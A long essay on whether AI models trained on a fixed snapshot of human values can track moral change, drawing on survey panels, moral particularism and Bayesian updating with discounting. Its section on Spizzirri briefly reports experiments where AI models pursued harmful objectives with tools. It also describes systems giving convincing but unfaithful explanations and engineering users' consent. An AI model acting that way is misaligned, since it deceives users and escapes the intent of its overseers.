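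Surveys can only track opinion on questions that somebody thought to ask. Gallup first asked about the morality of changing one's gender in 2021, so there is no earlier data to compare with the fall in acceptance from 46 to 38 per cent by 2026. Surveys also drop questions when people stop disagreeing about them. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and that three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A model trained only on current survey questions would have no data on this change.

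### Changing minds and changing generations

A society's attitudes can change because people change their minds. They can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and young people with different views reach adulthood. Sociologists call this second process cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in a given year or period.

Generational replacement changes approval rates slowly. If new adults replace a share $r$ of the adult population each year, and their approval rate is $g$ points higher than that of the people they replace, approval rises by $r\times g$ points a year. With a turnover of 2 per cent and a gap of 50 points, that is one point a year. Even if every newcomer approved and everyone they replaced had disapproved, the rise would be only two points a year.

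Acceptance of same-sex relations rose by nine points between 1990 and 1993. Even under that extreme assumption, replacement could have produced only six points in three years, so some people must have changed their answers. Replacement can't explain the fall after 2022 either, because young adults are more accepting than old ones and their arrival should have raised the figure.

*Sexual morality*, an analysis of the General Social Survey up to 2024, separates differences between birth cohorts from changes that affect all cohorts in the same year. Most of the change in attitudes to premarital sex came from differences between cohorts. More than 70 per cent of Americans born in 1900 considered it always or almost always wrong, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 2000s. Changes shared by all cohorts amounted to only about eight points from peak to trough. Of the four questions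 studied, the one on same-sex relations showed by far the largest shared changes, although cohort differences mattered there too. The analysis has no separate term for ageing, so any tendency to grow stricter with age would be mixed in with the other two effects.

Repeated surveys of different people can't show directly whether any one person has changed. For that, researchers need a panel, in which the same people answer several times. Kiley and Vaisey used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, with three interviews about two years apart, to study 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

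$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\phi\beta y_2+(1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the three answers, $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and $\phi$ is the weight on the second answer relative to the first. If people who change their minds keep their new opinions, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and $\phi$ moves towards 1. If they only drift temporarily from a settled opinion, the first answer predicts the third as well as the second does, and $\phi$ stays at 0.5.

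Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 questions. Most estimates of $\phi$ were between 0.5 and 0.6. For example, between the first and second interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after rape. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 would have given the new answer again at the third interview. 147 did, 18 more than expected, so Kiley and Vaisey conclude that there is evidence of lasting change for less than 1 per cent of respondents.

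That count seems slightly too low. Suppose $k$ people changed for good and the remaining $257-k$ were equally likely to keep the new answer or go back. Then $k+(257-k)/2=147$, so $k$ is 37, or about 1.6 per cent of respondents. That is a small share over two years, but if all the lasting changes went the same way and continued at that rate, they could add up to about 40 points in fifty years. In reality, some people move each way, so their changes partly cancel out. A four-year panel can therefore show little lasting change even when people change a good deal over a lifetime.

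The panels have another weakness for measuring social change. If everyone became a little more accepting between interviews, the constant $\alpha$ would absorb the shift and $\phi$ would not reflect it. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly addressed this with a method that also looks at changes in the average answer. They applied it separately to each question in each panel, for 536 tests. A model of settled opinions fitted better in 71 per cent of the tests and a model of lasting change in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. A model with no lasting personal change and no change in the average gave an acceptable fit in 83 per cent.

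These results suggest that values usually change as younger cohorts replace older ones, but gay rights is one of the exceptions. Vaisey and Kiley note that attitudes on some gay-rights questions seemed to change during the panels. Across the wider General Social Survey, people born in the same years also gave more liberal answers in later surveys on 51 per cent of the variables studied and more conservative answers on 11 per cent, so cohorts don't simply keep the views they started with.

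Younger and older adults differed fairly consistently in how much they changed on only 22 of the 108 questions with some evidence of lasting change. Younger adults changed more on 14 of these, and for some, including whether most people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30. Older adults changed more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until later in life.

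Other sociologists doubt that adults are so settled. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes change after major life transitions, and uses six long-running panels to test a model that allows for both early influences and later change. The disagreement may partly reflect the length of time studied. Few people have a child, retire or lose a spouse in any four-year period, but most go through several such transitions in a lifetime.

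How attitudes change affects how a frozen model fails. If they change because younger generations replace older ones, a model from 2000 stays about right for people who were adults then and goes wrong mostly about those who grew up later. Its operators could predict much of the error by comparing the young with the old. At one point a year, the model would be ten points off after a decade. If people change their minds, the model becomes wrong even about the individuals whose answers it learned from, and this can happen within a few years. The direction of change can also reverse without much warning, as it did for attitudes to same-sex relations.

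### Different speeds and directions

Santos, Varnum and Grossmann's *Global Increases in Individualism* (2017) uses data from 78 countries covering about half a century. According to Daryani and colleagues' summary, it found that individualism has risen in nearly every society studied, but at sharply different speeds. Part of the evidence comes from practices such as living alone, and a change in practices isn't always a change in values. People may live alone because they value independence or because they can now afford to.

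Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that several Soviet successor states moved back towards survival and traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. This fits Inglehart's theory that people give more weight to self-expression when they feel economically secure. But the Soviet Union's political system and official ideology collapsed at the same time as its economy, so we can't isolate the effect of economic insecurity from these cases.

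Such reversals appeared in seven of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues traced across the map between about 1999 and 2023. They measured how straight each country's path was by dividing the distance between its first and last positions by the total distance it travelled. A country that moved 0.3 units in one direction and then 0.2 units back would score 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, while a country that never changed direction would score 1. Ten countries kept a fairly steady direction, four barely moved, and the data were insufficient to classify the other 19.

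Three or four surveys in two decades are therefore often too few to tell a trend from a reversal. In almost half of these countries, even the shape of recent change is uncertain, which limits how well a prior over change can be learned from such data.

National values have, on balance, moved apart since 1981. The World Values Survey asked the same 40 value questions in each of its first seven rounds, and the 76 countries with repeated surveys grew further apart on 27 of them. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent between their first and latest surveys, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

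Societies can also grow further apart while their values change in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable people consider homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. On this question, a model fixed to Canadian opinion in 2000 would have described Hong Kong in 2020 more accurately than Canada in 2020.

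Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values even as the world's regions have moved apart. Much of the global divergence comes from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant of individual choices while average views in Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable. In 33 countries with data for three decades, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant further change in the 2010s. A different set of questions might also give a different result.

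### What seems to stay the same

Surveys of attitudes tend to draw attention to change, because questions on which everyone agrees are uninteresting to report. There is also good evidence that people in very different societies care about similar kinds of things.

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values, including security, tradition, benevolence, achievement and self-direction, in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, so a person who cares a lot about tradition usually also cares about conformity. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as seeking power over others does with universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Schwartz and his colleagues have found roughly this pattern in samples from more than 80 countries. The average rankings are also surprisingly similar across countries, with benevolence usually near the top and power near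 the bottom.

If this is right, a model could contain a fixed map of which values tend to support or oppose one another. But as with Rokeach's list, it would still have to learn each society's ranking, since two societies with the same circle can disagree about whether children should above all be obedient or independent. The evidence comes from questionnaires that Schwartz designed around his own list, so they make it harder to discover a value he left out. Average rankings also hide a lot of disagreement between people in the same country.

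In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for stability in what people do rather than in abstract values. They started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages in which people judged such behaviour morally good or bad.

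Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk islanders of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and no region stood out.

This is striking agreement, but on fairly general points. The accounts also contain what outside observers chose to write down, so a missing passage doesn't show that a society lacked the norm. The study covers one record of each society, not changes over time. It was designed to test seven behaviours, so it can't show how much of morality lies outside them. It also doesn't rank those behaviours. A clerk whose superior tells her to cheat a customer has to choose between deference and fairness, and people in all 60 societies could approve of both without agreeing on what she should do.

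Societies also differ over whom a norm protects. People may all approve of helping their own group but disagree about who belongs to it. The Americans who wanted a law against interracial marriage in 1972 objected to certain couples marrying, not to marriage itself. Most people already saw marriage as good, and the later change in attitudes extended that view to interracial couples.

Application varies too, as with the father who stays at home. Most of the fast changes in the surveys are in scope or application.

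Some specific norms do last. In the General Social Survey, nearly everyone has condemned extramarital sex for more than fifty years, while opposition to premarital sex fell from about 47 to 20 per cent. *Sexual morality* suggests that objections based on immediate harm may be more stable than those based on religion or social convention. An affair breaks a promise and usually hurts someone in any decade. But the evidence is thin, because multiple-choice answers don't record people's reasons. Sex between young teenagers also carries obvious practical risks, yet opposition to it has fallen by about 15 points since 2005.

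## Can one fixed rule cover every context?

Most of the fast changes in the surveys were in how people applied a value or whom they thought it protected. This leaves room to defend a fixed model. If people kept the same value while their circumstances changed, a model that evaluates an action together with its circumstances could reach the new verdict without an update. Similarly, a thermostat turns the heating on in January and off in July without anyone changing the setting.

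In symbols, such a model computes

$$v=f(a,c)$$

where $a$ is the action, $c$ is a description of the circumstances and $v$ is the verdict. The function $f$ never changes. Two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same action with the same $f$ if each has different circumstances in mind.

### Lending at interest

According to Lewison (1999), in *Conflicts of Interest*, people regarded taking interest on loans as inherently evil from antiquity until the Protestant Reformation. Most people now accept it. A frozen model that sees only the words "he lent her money at interest" has to be wrong about one period or the other. It could do better if it saw the circumstances, as in these invented cases:

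| Why the borrower needs the money | Are there other lenders? | Verdict on charging interest |
|---|---|---|
| To feed a family after a failed harvest | No | Wrong |
| To buy a second loom for a busy workshop | Yes | Acceptable |
| To pay for urgent surgery | No | Wrong |
| To buy a house | Yes | Acceptable |

All four verdicts follow from a single rule against profiting from someone who is desperate and has nowhere else to go. Suppose nine in ten loans in an ancient village resemble the first case, and nine in ten in a modern city resemble the second. If a visitor asks about lending at interest in general, the villagers will condemn it and the city residents will accept it, although both follow the same rule.

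Whether it is right to interrupt a speaker also depends on context. It is rude at a funeral and right if the building is on fire. In some families it is friendly, because listeners interrupt to show interest. The family example is harder for a defender of fixed rules, because whether an interruption offends anyone depends on what people expect, and that expectation is itself a norm. The rule "don't offend the speaker" can stay fixed only if someone keeps telling the model what currently offends people, which old stories can't do.

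### Do people disagree about values or about the situation?

The argument about interest comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker, who used it in 1939 against ethical relativism. Ragsdale quotes his explanation in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (2003). In biblical times, people mostly borrowed out of vital need, so a lender who charged interest exploited them. Under capitalism, people borrow money "as capital for profitable production", and it is fair for the lender to share in the profits. Duncker concluded that the two periods had judged different practices that shared a name.

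He proposed that people who understand a situation in the same way will also value it in the same way. Solomon Asch developed this into what he called relational determination, in which an act's value depends on its meaning and its meaning depends on the context. Asch held that relativism required people to judge the identical situation in opposite ways, and that most supposed examples failed this test because the situations differed.

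If Duncker and Asch were right, everyone would share one $f$, and designers of a fixed model would only have to describe the circumstances properly. Ragsdale also offers some evidence that people can mean different things by the same value label. When he asked people to explain the values they had ranked on Rokeach's questionnaire, those who ranked equality first meant something quite different by it from those who ranked it last. This is a problem for the survey comparisons in the previous section, which assume that respondents rank the same things.

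But Duncker's account of interest doesn't fully fit the history. People who thought interest inherently evil objected to it whatever the loan was for. He may be right about why the prohibition made sense in a poor farming society, but that doesn't mean its supporters would have made an exception for a prosperous weaver.

"Meaning" may also be defined so broadly that it includes the disagreement it was supposed to explain. Ragsdale applies the theory to abortion and traces the dispute to different beliefs about whether the fetus is a fully human being. Two people could agree on every biological fact and still disagree about that. If their disagreement counts as a difference in how they understand the situation, so does every moral disagreement, and no evidence could count against the theory.

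The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for evidence through fieldwork among the Hopi in the 1940s and 1950s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* recounts, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. He tried to find a factual belief that would explain this, such as that animals can't feel pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife, but the Hopi he spoke to held neither belief. He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude" between the Hopi and white Americans.

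Michele Moody-Adams replied, citing Duncker, that practices have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider can't be sure that both sides are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that careful interviews can settle a good deal, and that if they can't, nobody is entitled to claim hidden agreement either. The logic seems right to me, but one philosopher's failure to find a relevant belief is still fairly weak evidence that none existed. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Moral Psychology*, John Ladd did similar work among the Navaho and was somewhat more optimistic about resolving such disagreements.

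Stronger evidence comes from a study that gave Northern and Southern employers the same facts. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones to the killer, but the regions did not differ in their response to the thief. Nisbett and Cohen trace the difference to a culture of honour among herders, who had to deter thieves themselves because they couldn't rely on the state. The attitude remains even though herding has almost disappeared from the South and the region now has police. A model that predicted values from present circumstances would have predicted that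 the attitude would disappear too.

The defender could add more inputs, such as where the person judging grew up or what year it is. With the date as an input, a fixed rule can match any history of opinion, however erratic, because it can list what people thought at each date. The list could have "improper" for the stay-at-home father in 1955 and "proper" in 2025, but it would contain no information about 2060.

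Nearly all philosophers accept supervenience, the claim that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Supervenience guarantees that some function leads from complete descriptions to correct verdicts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides in the debate about moral principles agree that this function isn't a principle, because it may be an enormous list full of irrelevant detail that explains nothing. The existence of a fixed function therefore establishes very little. A fixed model needs a function that a learner can find from a limited number of examples and apply to new ones.

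### Is there a pattern to learn?

Moral particularists doubt that one fixed rule, at least in the form of a principle, can cover every context. Their most prominent defender, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a consideration can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but it can also be a reason to keep quiet. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson, 2016) repeats Dancy's example of a borrowed book. Having borrowed the book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but it no longer is if you discover that the lender stole it.

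Dancy calls this view holism. It rules out models that give each feature a fixed weight and add up the weights, but it doesn't rule out a fixed function. Let $h$ be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 otherwise, and let $m$ be 1 at a funeral and 0 elsewhere. The score

$$s=h(1-2m)$$

gives a funny remark 1 point at a party and −1 at a funeral. The formula never changes, although the direction in which humour counts does. Neural networks learn combinations like this routinely. Critics of particularism make the same point about Kant, on whose view (as they read him) someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when morality permits that happiness and the means of getting it.

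Particularism therefore needs the further claim that no finite set of principles could cover all the ways circumstances change a reason. John McDowell thought that a good person knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". Such a person sees what matters in a situation because upbringing and experience have trained them to. Some particularists go further and hold that morality is shapeless, meaning that the actions we correctly call wrong have nothing in common that we could describe without moral terms. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of this view.

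The best-known objection comes from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely understand one another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that nobody could learn such a word if no pattern united the examples.

If whether an action is permissible depends on context, a learner needs a statistical prior that favours some patterns over others to judge situations it hasn't seen. Suppose that five yes-or-no circumstances might matter. They combine into 32 situations, and a rule may permit or forbid the action in each, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. After a learner has seen the right verdict for 31 situations, two rules remain, and they disagree about the last one. Without some reason to expect a pattern, the learner can't tell which is right. With 20 circumstances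 there are over a million situations, far more than the 1,387 sentences that Frazier and colleagues took from their comic strip.

McDowell could answer that wrong actions do have something in common, but that only people who share the relevant moral outlook can see it. Generalists reply that people can also "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, even though grammar has rules. Language models strengthen this reply because they learned to write grammatical sentences from examples, without being given the rules. A trained network is a finite function with billions of numbers in it, and it can give the right verdict without being a principle that anyone could state or teach.

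However, the learning argument gives only limited support to frozen models. It shows that people who learn "improper" from one another's examples must have learned a shared pattern. Children did this in 1955 and still do, but the two generations may have learned different patterns, each learnable from the examples of its time, with no simple rule that covers both.

Both generalists and particularists have reason to prefer stories to lists of rules. Generalists can treat stories as data, since a learner with enough varied stories could find the pattern and keep it. For particularists, stories train a person to notice what matters. *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, by Jackson, explains that particularists reject moral education based on learning and applying rules, because they think moral reasoning requires attention to the salient features of each situation.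 Riedl's agent is surprisingly close to this ideal, since it tends to avoid stealing even though it has learned no rule against it.

Neither view supports training on single sentences. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a reprint of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's chapter from 2000, opens with a person who breaks a promise, which seems wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. A sentence classifier would be given only the broken promise. The two views differ more on what happens after training. Someone who has found the right pattern can stop looking at examples. Some particularists concede that a skill may fail in completely new circumstances, so a particularist would want the learner to keep practising.

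### When people lack the concept

Cases are harder when they involve concepts that didn't exist when the model was trained. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept touching her. Wood had no accepted name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" when she applied for unemployment benefit, and the authorities turned her down. Women who met to compare such experiences then settled on the term "sexual harassment".

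A model from 1960 might have had only the category "flirting". Suppose it turns each situation $x$ into a description $d(x)$ in its own terms and then judges the description:

$$v=f(d(x))$$

If a model represents both a colleague's welcome invitation and a manager's unwelcome touch as "flirting", it gives them the same verdict whatever $f$ is. More training on verdicts can't separate them, just as more evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that a learner has assigned a probability of zero.

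Technology often creates cases like this. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) discusses mechanical ventilation, which made doctors and families decide whether to end life support for a living person. They had never had to apply their values to that question before. The contraceptive pill gave women private and direct control over whether they became pregnant, so questions about sex before marriage became less closely tied to questions about unplanned children.

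Duncker's view could explain part of the change in values that followed the pill. A fixed rule against risking a child one can't support has different implications once reliable contraception is available. But some people also came to value sexual freedom for its own sake, and Nickel argues that others changed in different ways. For many Black Americans, the pill arrived alongside forced sterilisation, as one of several technologies that stigmatised their having children. Many evangelicals' values changed in yet another way. Knowing that the pill was available wouldn't be enough to predict what any of these groups came to value.

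New values can also appear without replacing old ones. Nickel's example is a teenager in the 1990s who spends his evenings online and comes to care about open access and anonymity there, while his values elsewhere stay the same. A model of teenage values from 1985 would have had nothing about the internet, though everything it did cover would still have been right. Some new values take time to get a name. People disliked old photographs and posts staying online indefinitely before anyone spoke of a "right to be forgotten".

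Nickel considers treating values as relative to a context, which would suit a fixed function well. For instance, people accept more surveillance at work than at home, and a model could learn both standards. But when people started working from home, both contexts applied at once, and nothing in either standard would determine which one should take priority.

The defender's best reply is that language is flexible enough to describe new cases in old words. Without any new words, an English speaker in 1960 could have said that a manager kept touching a typist, that she had asked him to stop, and that she feared losing her job if she complained. The sentence "Let people have embarrassing old photographs taken down" also uses no new words. A language model can use such descriptions, unlike a classifier with a fixed set of categories, and it may well judge the cases sensibly by the standards it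 already has.

I think this answers the strongest form of the objection, that a frozen model couldn't represent the new case. A practical difficulty remains, because someone has to notice which facts to include. Wood could have described what the professor did, but she had to give a reason for leaving on a form, and she and the officials who read it shared no category that made those facts relevant. Once people had the term, they could recognise separate incidents as examples of one wrong and ask employers to forbid it. A model from 1960 could give the right answer about the typist if asked the right question, and still describe the office as friendly if asked to summarise it.

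### The Specification Trap

In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Spizzirri argues that the problem is worse for AI because capable systems change the world in which they act. His argument extends the frame problem, an AI puzzle John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 about how a reasoning program works out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. In his version, designers can't know which features of a future situation will matter morally when their own system will help create that situation. He concludes that any fixed encoding of values will fit later contexts badly.

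In his first example, a system learns to value transparency, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Clear explanation and faithful explanation are now different things, but the original encoding doesn't distinguish between them. In his second example, a system learns to get consent, meaning explicit approval, before it acts. It then builds such a close relationship with its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused.

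Spizzirri combines this with two other philosophical problems. One is the gap between what people value and what they ought to value. The other is Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no correct set of weights exists. He argues that the usual remedy for each of the three problems depends on something that another of them rules out. A specification falls into the trap when it stops updating from the process it governs. Retraining doesn't fix this, in his view, because it only supplies a "fresher dead snapshot". A system would escape only if it could revise both its objective and its concepts through continuing interaction with people.

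His examples don't support such a general conclusion. People knew long before AI that a persuasive explanation may not be the true one, and that a swindler can befriend a widow before asking her to sign something. These distinctions existed before anyone encoded the values, but the designers in his examples left them out. The examples show that explicit approval is a poor definition of consent, which is a good reason not to reduce a value to a checkbox. A model trained on a large library of fiction would have been exposed to many charming swindlers, so the examples are weaker evidence against learning values from stories than against using short definitions.

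Spizzirri also overstates the problem with retraining by saying that new preference data will arrive in the old conceptual vocabulary. People coin new terms and use them, so text collected after the 1970s contains "sexual harassment", and a model trained on it can learn the concept. New terms take time to appear, but until they do, most people lack the concept as well.

Berlin's problem doesn't favor the open system that Spizzirri prefers over a fixed one. An open system would still have to act when liberty and equality conflict, and he says it would decide case by case instead of using fixed overall weights. A fixed function of context can also decide case by case, although it can't be revised later.

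Spizzirri cites experiments in which AI models pursued harmful objectives when they had tools and could act on their own. These results are worrying, but they are evidence about whether systems act on the values their developers intended, not about whether an encoding of those values had gone out of date.

A weaker version of Spizzirri's argument holds. No finite set of stories can include every distinction that people will later find important, and a system that changes how people live will probably run into the missing ones sooner. How much this matters depends on how often the system runs into them and what it is allowed to do in the meantime. Spizzirri accepts closed specifications for limited tools that people monitor from outside, and limits his warning to autonomous systems.

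Spizzirri also acknowledges that his alternative may be a placeholder for a solution. A system that revises its own concepts needs a way to tell improvement from drift or manipulation, and he leaves open how it could. A fixed test supplied by its designers would be another closed specification.

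## Can a fixed prior follow a target that moves?

Even a system that keeps revising its values has to start from a prior, and a simple calculation shows how long that prior continues to matter. Suppose a learner has read old stories set in a small town, which give it a prior equivalent to 1,000 judgements of stay-at-home fathers, 13 per cent of them approving. Approval in the town has since risen to 62 per cent, and each year the learner hears 100 new judgements at that rate. The rise in this hypothetical town is the same size as the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations between 1990 and 2021.

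### One prior, used in three ways

A frozen model ignores the new judgements. Its estimate stays at 13 per cent, which is 49 points too low every year.

An updated prior adds the new judgements to the old ones. For an approval rate, Bayes' rule comes down to this kind of counting if the prior has a convenient shape. The learner starts with 130 approvals out of 1,000, so after $t$ years its estimate is

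$$p_t=\frac{130+62t}{1000+100t}$$

That gives 192/1,100, or 17.5 per cent, after one year and 750/2,000, or 37.5 per cent, after ten.

A learner can also discount old evidence. Suppose it multiplies all its existing counts by 0.8 each year before adding the new ones. After ten years, the original 1,000 judgements count for only $1000\times0.8^{10}$, or about 107. The 1,000 newer judgements have also lost some weight and count for about 446. The estimate is then

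$$\frac{107\times0.13+446\times0.62}{107+446}\approx0.525$$

| Years of new evidence | Frozen | Updated | Updated with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 13% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 13% | 29.3% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 13% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 45.7% | 60.9% |
| 30 | 13% | 49.8% | 61.9% |

Discounting has little effect in the first year but a large one after ten. If the learner could only label the fathers' behaviour proper or improper, it would switch to the majority's label in the ninth year with discounting and in the 31st without it.

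### Why ordinary updating slows down

Another way to write the ordinary update is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}+\frac{m}{n+m}\,(q-p_{\text{old}})$$

where $n$ is the number of judgements the learner already has, $m$ is the number of new ones and $q$ is the share of new ones that approve. The fraction $m/(n+m)$ shrinks as $n$ grows. It is 100/1,100 in the first year and 100/2,100 in the eleventh, so the estimate rises by 4.5 points in the first year but by only 1.2 in the eleventh.

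The learner's mistake is to assume that all the judgements come from one unchanging source. If they did, old judgements would be as informative about the town today as new ones, and a learner with 2,000 of them would be right to change its estimate little after another hundred. After ten years, the learner has equal numbers of old and new judgements, so its estimate of 37.5 per cent is the average of the two periods, a rate the town never had if approval jumped from 13 to 62 per cent.

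Reversals make this worse. Suppose approval fell from 62 to 50 per cent after the tenth year. The learner's estimate of 37.5 per cent would keep rising, because 50 is still higher, so it would show growing acceptance in a town that had become less accepting.

### How many judgements is a prior worth?

The example assumes that the stories count as much as 1,000 judgements. If they counted only as much as ten, the ordinary learner would reach 57.5 per cent after one year instead of 17.5. Both priors start at 13 per cent, so nobody could tell them apart by comparing their starting estimates.

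Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this hidden weight in nine open-weight language models. They gave a model evidence about a coin, added new tosses and checked how far its prediction moved. If $a$ is the influence of the old evidence on the final prediction and $S$ is the influence of $m$ new observations, the old evidence is worth

$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

new observations. For the ordinary learner in the town, $a$ is 1,000/1,100 and $S$ is 100/1,100 in the first year, so $w$ is 1,000, as it should be.

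The language models did much worse. Depending on the model, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 new tosses when the researchers listed them individually, and between 9 and 151 when they gave only the totals. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the 64 tosses were worth between 58 and 67, whether they were listed individually or given as totals.

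Moral judgements are harder to count than coin tosses, so a developer who gives a language model old stories and new opinions has little reason to assume that it will weigh them correctly. The model might give the stories too much weight or stop using them after a few conversations, and its first answer wouldn't show which.

### What discounting costs

Discounting discards information, which makes the estimate noisier. If the learner discounts past evidence by a fifth each year and receives 100 new judgements, its total evidence settles at the equivalent of 500 judgements, because $0.8\times500+100=500$. If approval stayed at 62 per cent for a century, the ordinary learner's estimate would become steadily more precise. The discounting learner's estimate would keep fluctuating, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or about five points with only ten new judgements a year.

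Discounting also makes the learner easier to manipulate. If someone added 100 fabricated disapprovals to the 100 real judgements in the eleventh year, the ordinary learner's estimate would be 36.9 per cent instead of 38.7. The discounting learner's would be 45.8 per cent instead of 54.2, which would change its conclusion from approval to disapproval. The discounting learner would give the fabrications less weight over time, though, while the ordinary learner would always count them in full.

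Discounting old evidence can also weaken a learner's grasp of norms that nobody talks about. If people still accept a norm but don't mention it for 20 years, 1,000 old judgements in its favour end up counting for only about 12. The estimate stays the same, but a handful of people giving insincere judgements could now overturn it. Stories and conversations often leave out what everyone takes for granted, so a learner that discounts all old evidence equally may lose its firmest norms.

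Some language models seem to discount without anyone having asked them to. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave small models 100 observations from a source that changed abruptly halfway through, such as a loaded die whose favoured face switched. They compared the models' predictions with those of a learner that weakens its old belief before each update:

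$$p'(\theta)\propto p(\theta)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, with 1 meaning perfect memory. For a learner that counts judgements, a $\gamma$ of 0.8 multiplies the old counts by 0.8, as in the town example. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 for every model, and models trained to follow instructions discounted more heavily. The test compared discounting only with perfect memory, so the models may have been doing something else that resembles discounting.

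*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) observes that the usual methods for training language models on human preferences assume those preferences stay the same. It proposes a method that deliberately gives older comparisons less weight, based on a model in which the appeal of an answer can change over time.

### Targets that drift

Choosing a discount amounts to guessing how fast the target moves. Statisticians can make the guess explicit by including movement in the model. In a simple drift model, the approval rate takes a small random step each year:

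$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The steps $\varepsilon_t$ average zero and have a typical size $\sigma$. Once the best learner for this model has been running for a while, it moves a constant fraction $K$ of the way towards each year's new average. The right fraction satisfies

$$\sigma^2=\frac{K^2\,r}{1-K}$$

where $r$ is the sampling variance of one year's average, about 0.0024 for 100 judgements at 62 per cent. The discounting learner ends up with $K=0.2$, since each year's 100 judgements make up a fifth of its 500. Solving for $\sigma$ gives about 1.1 percentage points, so a discount of a fifth suits a town whose approval wanders by about a point a year.

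American acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 49 points in 31 years, mostly in one direction. Random steps of 1.1 points would typically add up to only about six points in that time, because many of them cancel out. A learner that discounted by a fifth would have trailed a steady rise of that speed by about six points. Adding a trend to the model would remove the lag, but the estimate would then overshoot when opinion turned, as it did after 2022.

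### Targets that jump

Opinion can also stay the same for years and then change suddenly. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a learner that tracks how long it may have been since the last change. In the simplest version, the chance of a change is $1/\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is the average number of steps between changes.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 50 years, so the chance of a jump in any year is 2 per cent, and a jump can land on any approval rate. The learner then hears 62 approvals in a year's 100 judgements for the first time. If approval were still around 13 per cent, the chance of this would be less than 1 in $10^{25}$. After a jump to an unknown rate, it would be about 1 in 100. The learner becomes practically certain that approval has jumped, stops relying on the 1,000 old judgements and reaches an estimate of about 62 per cent in a single year. Even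 six approvals among the first ten judgements would have made a jump about three times as probable as no jump.

A well-organised campaign would have the same effect. If somebody supplied 100 false answers in place of the real ones, this learner would drop 1,000 honest judgements in a year.

Both kinds of learner still start from a fixed prior, but it is a prior over how the target changes. Someone chose the step size or the average length of a period before any evidence arrived. A learner can estimate these quantities too, but then it needs a prior for them.

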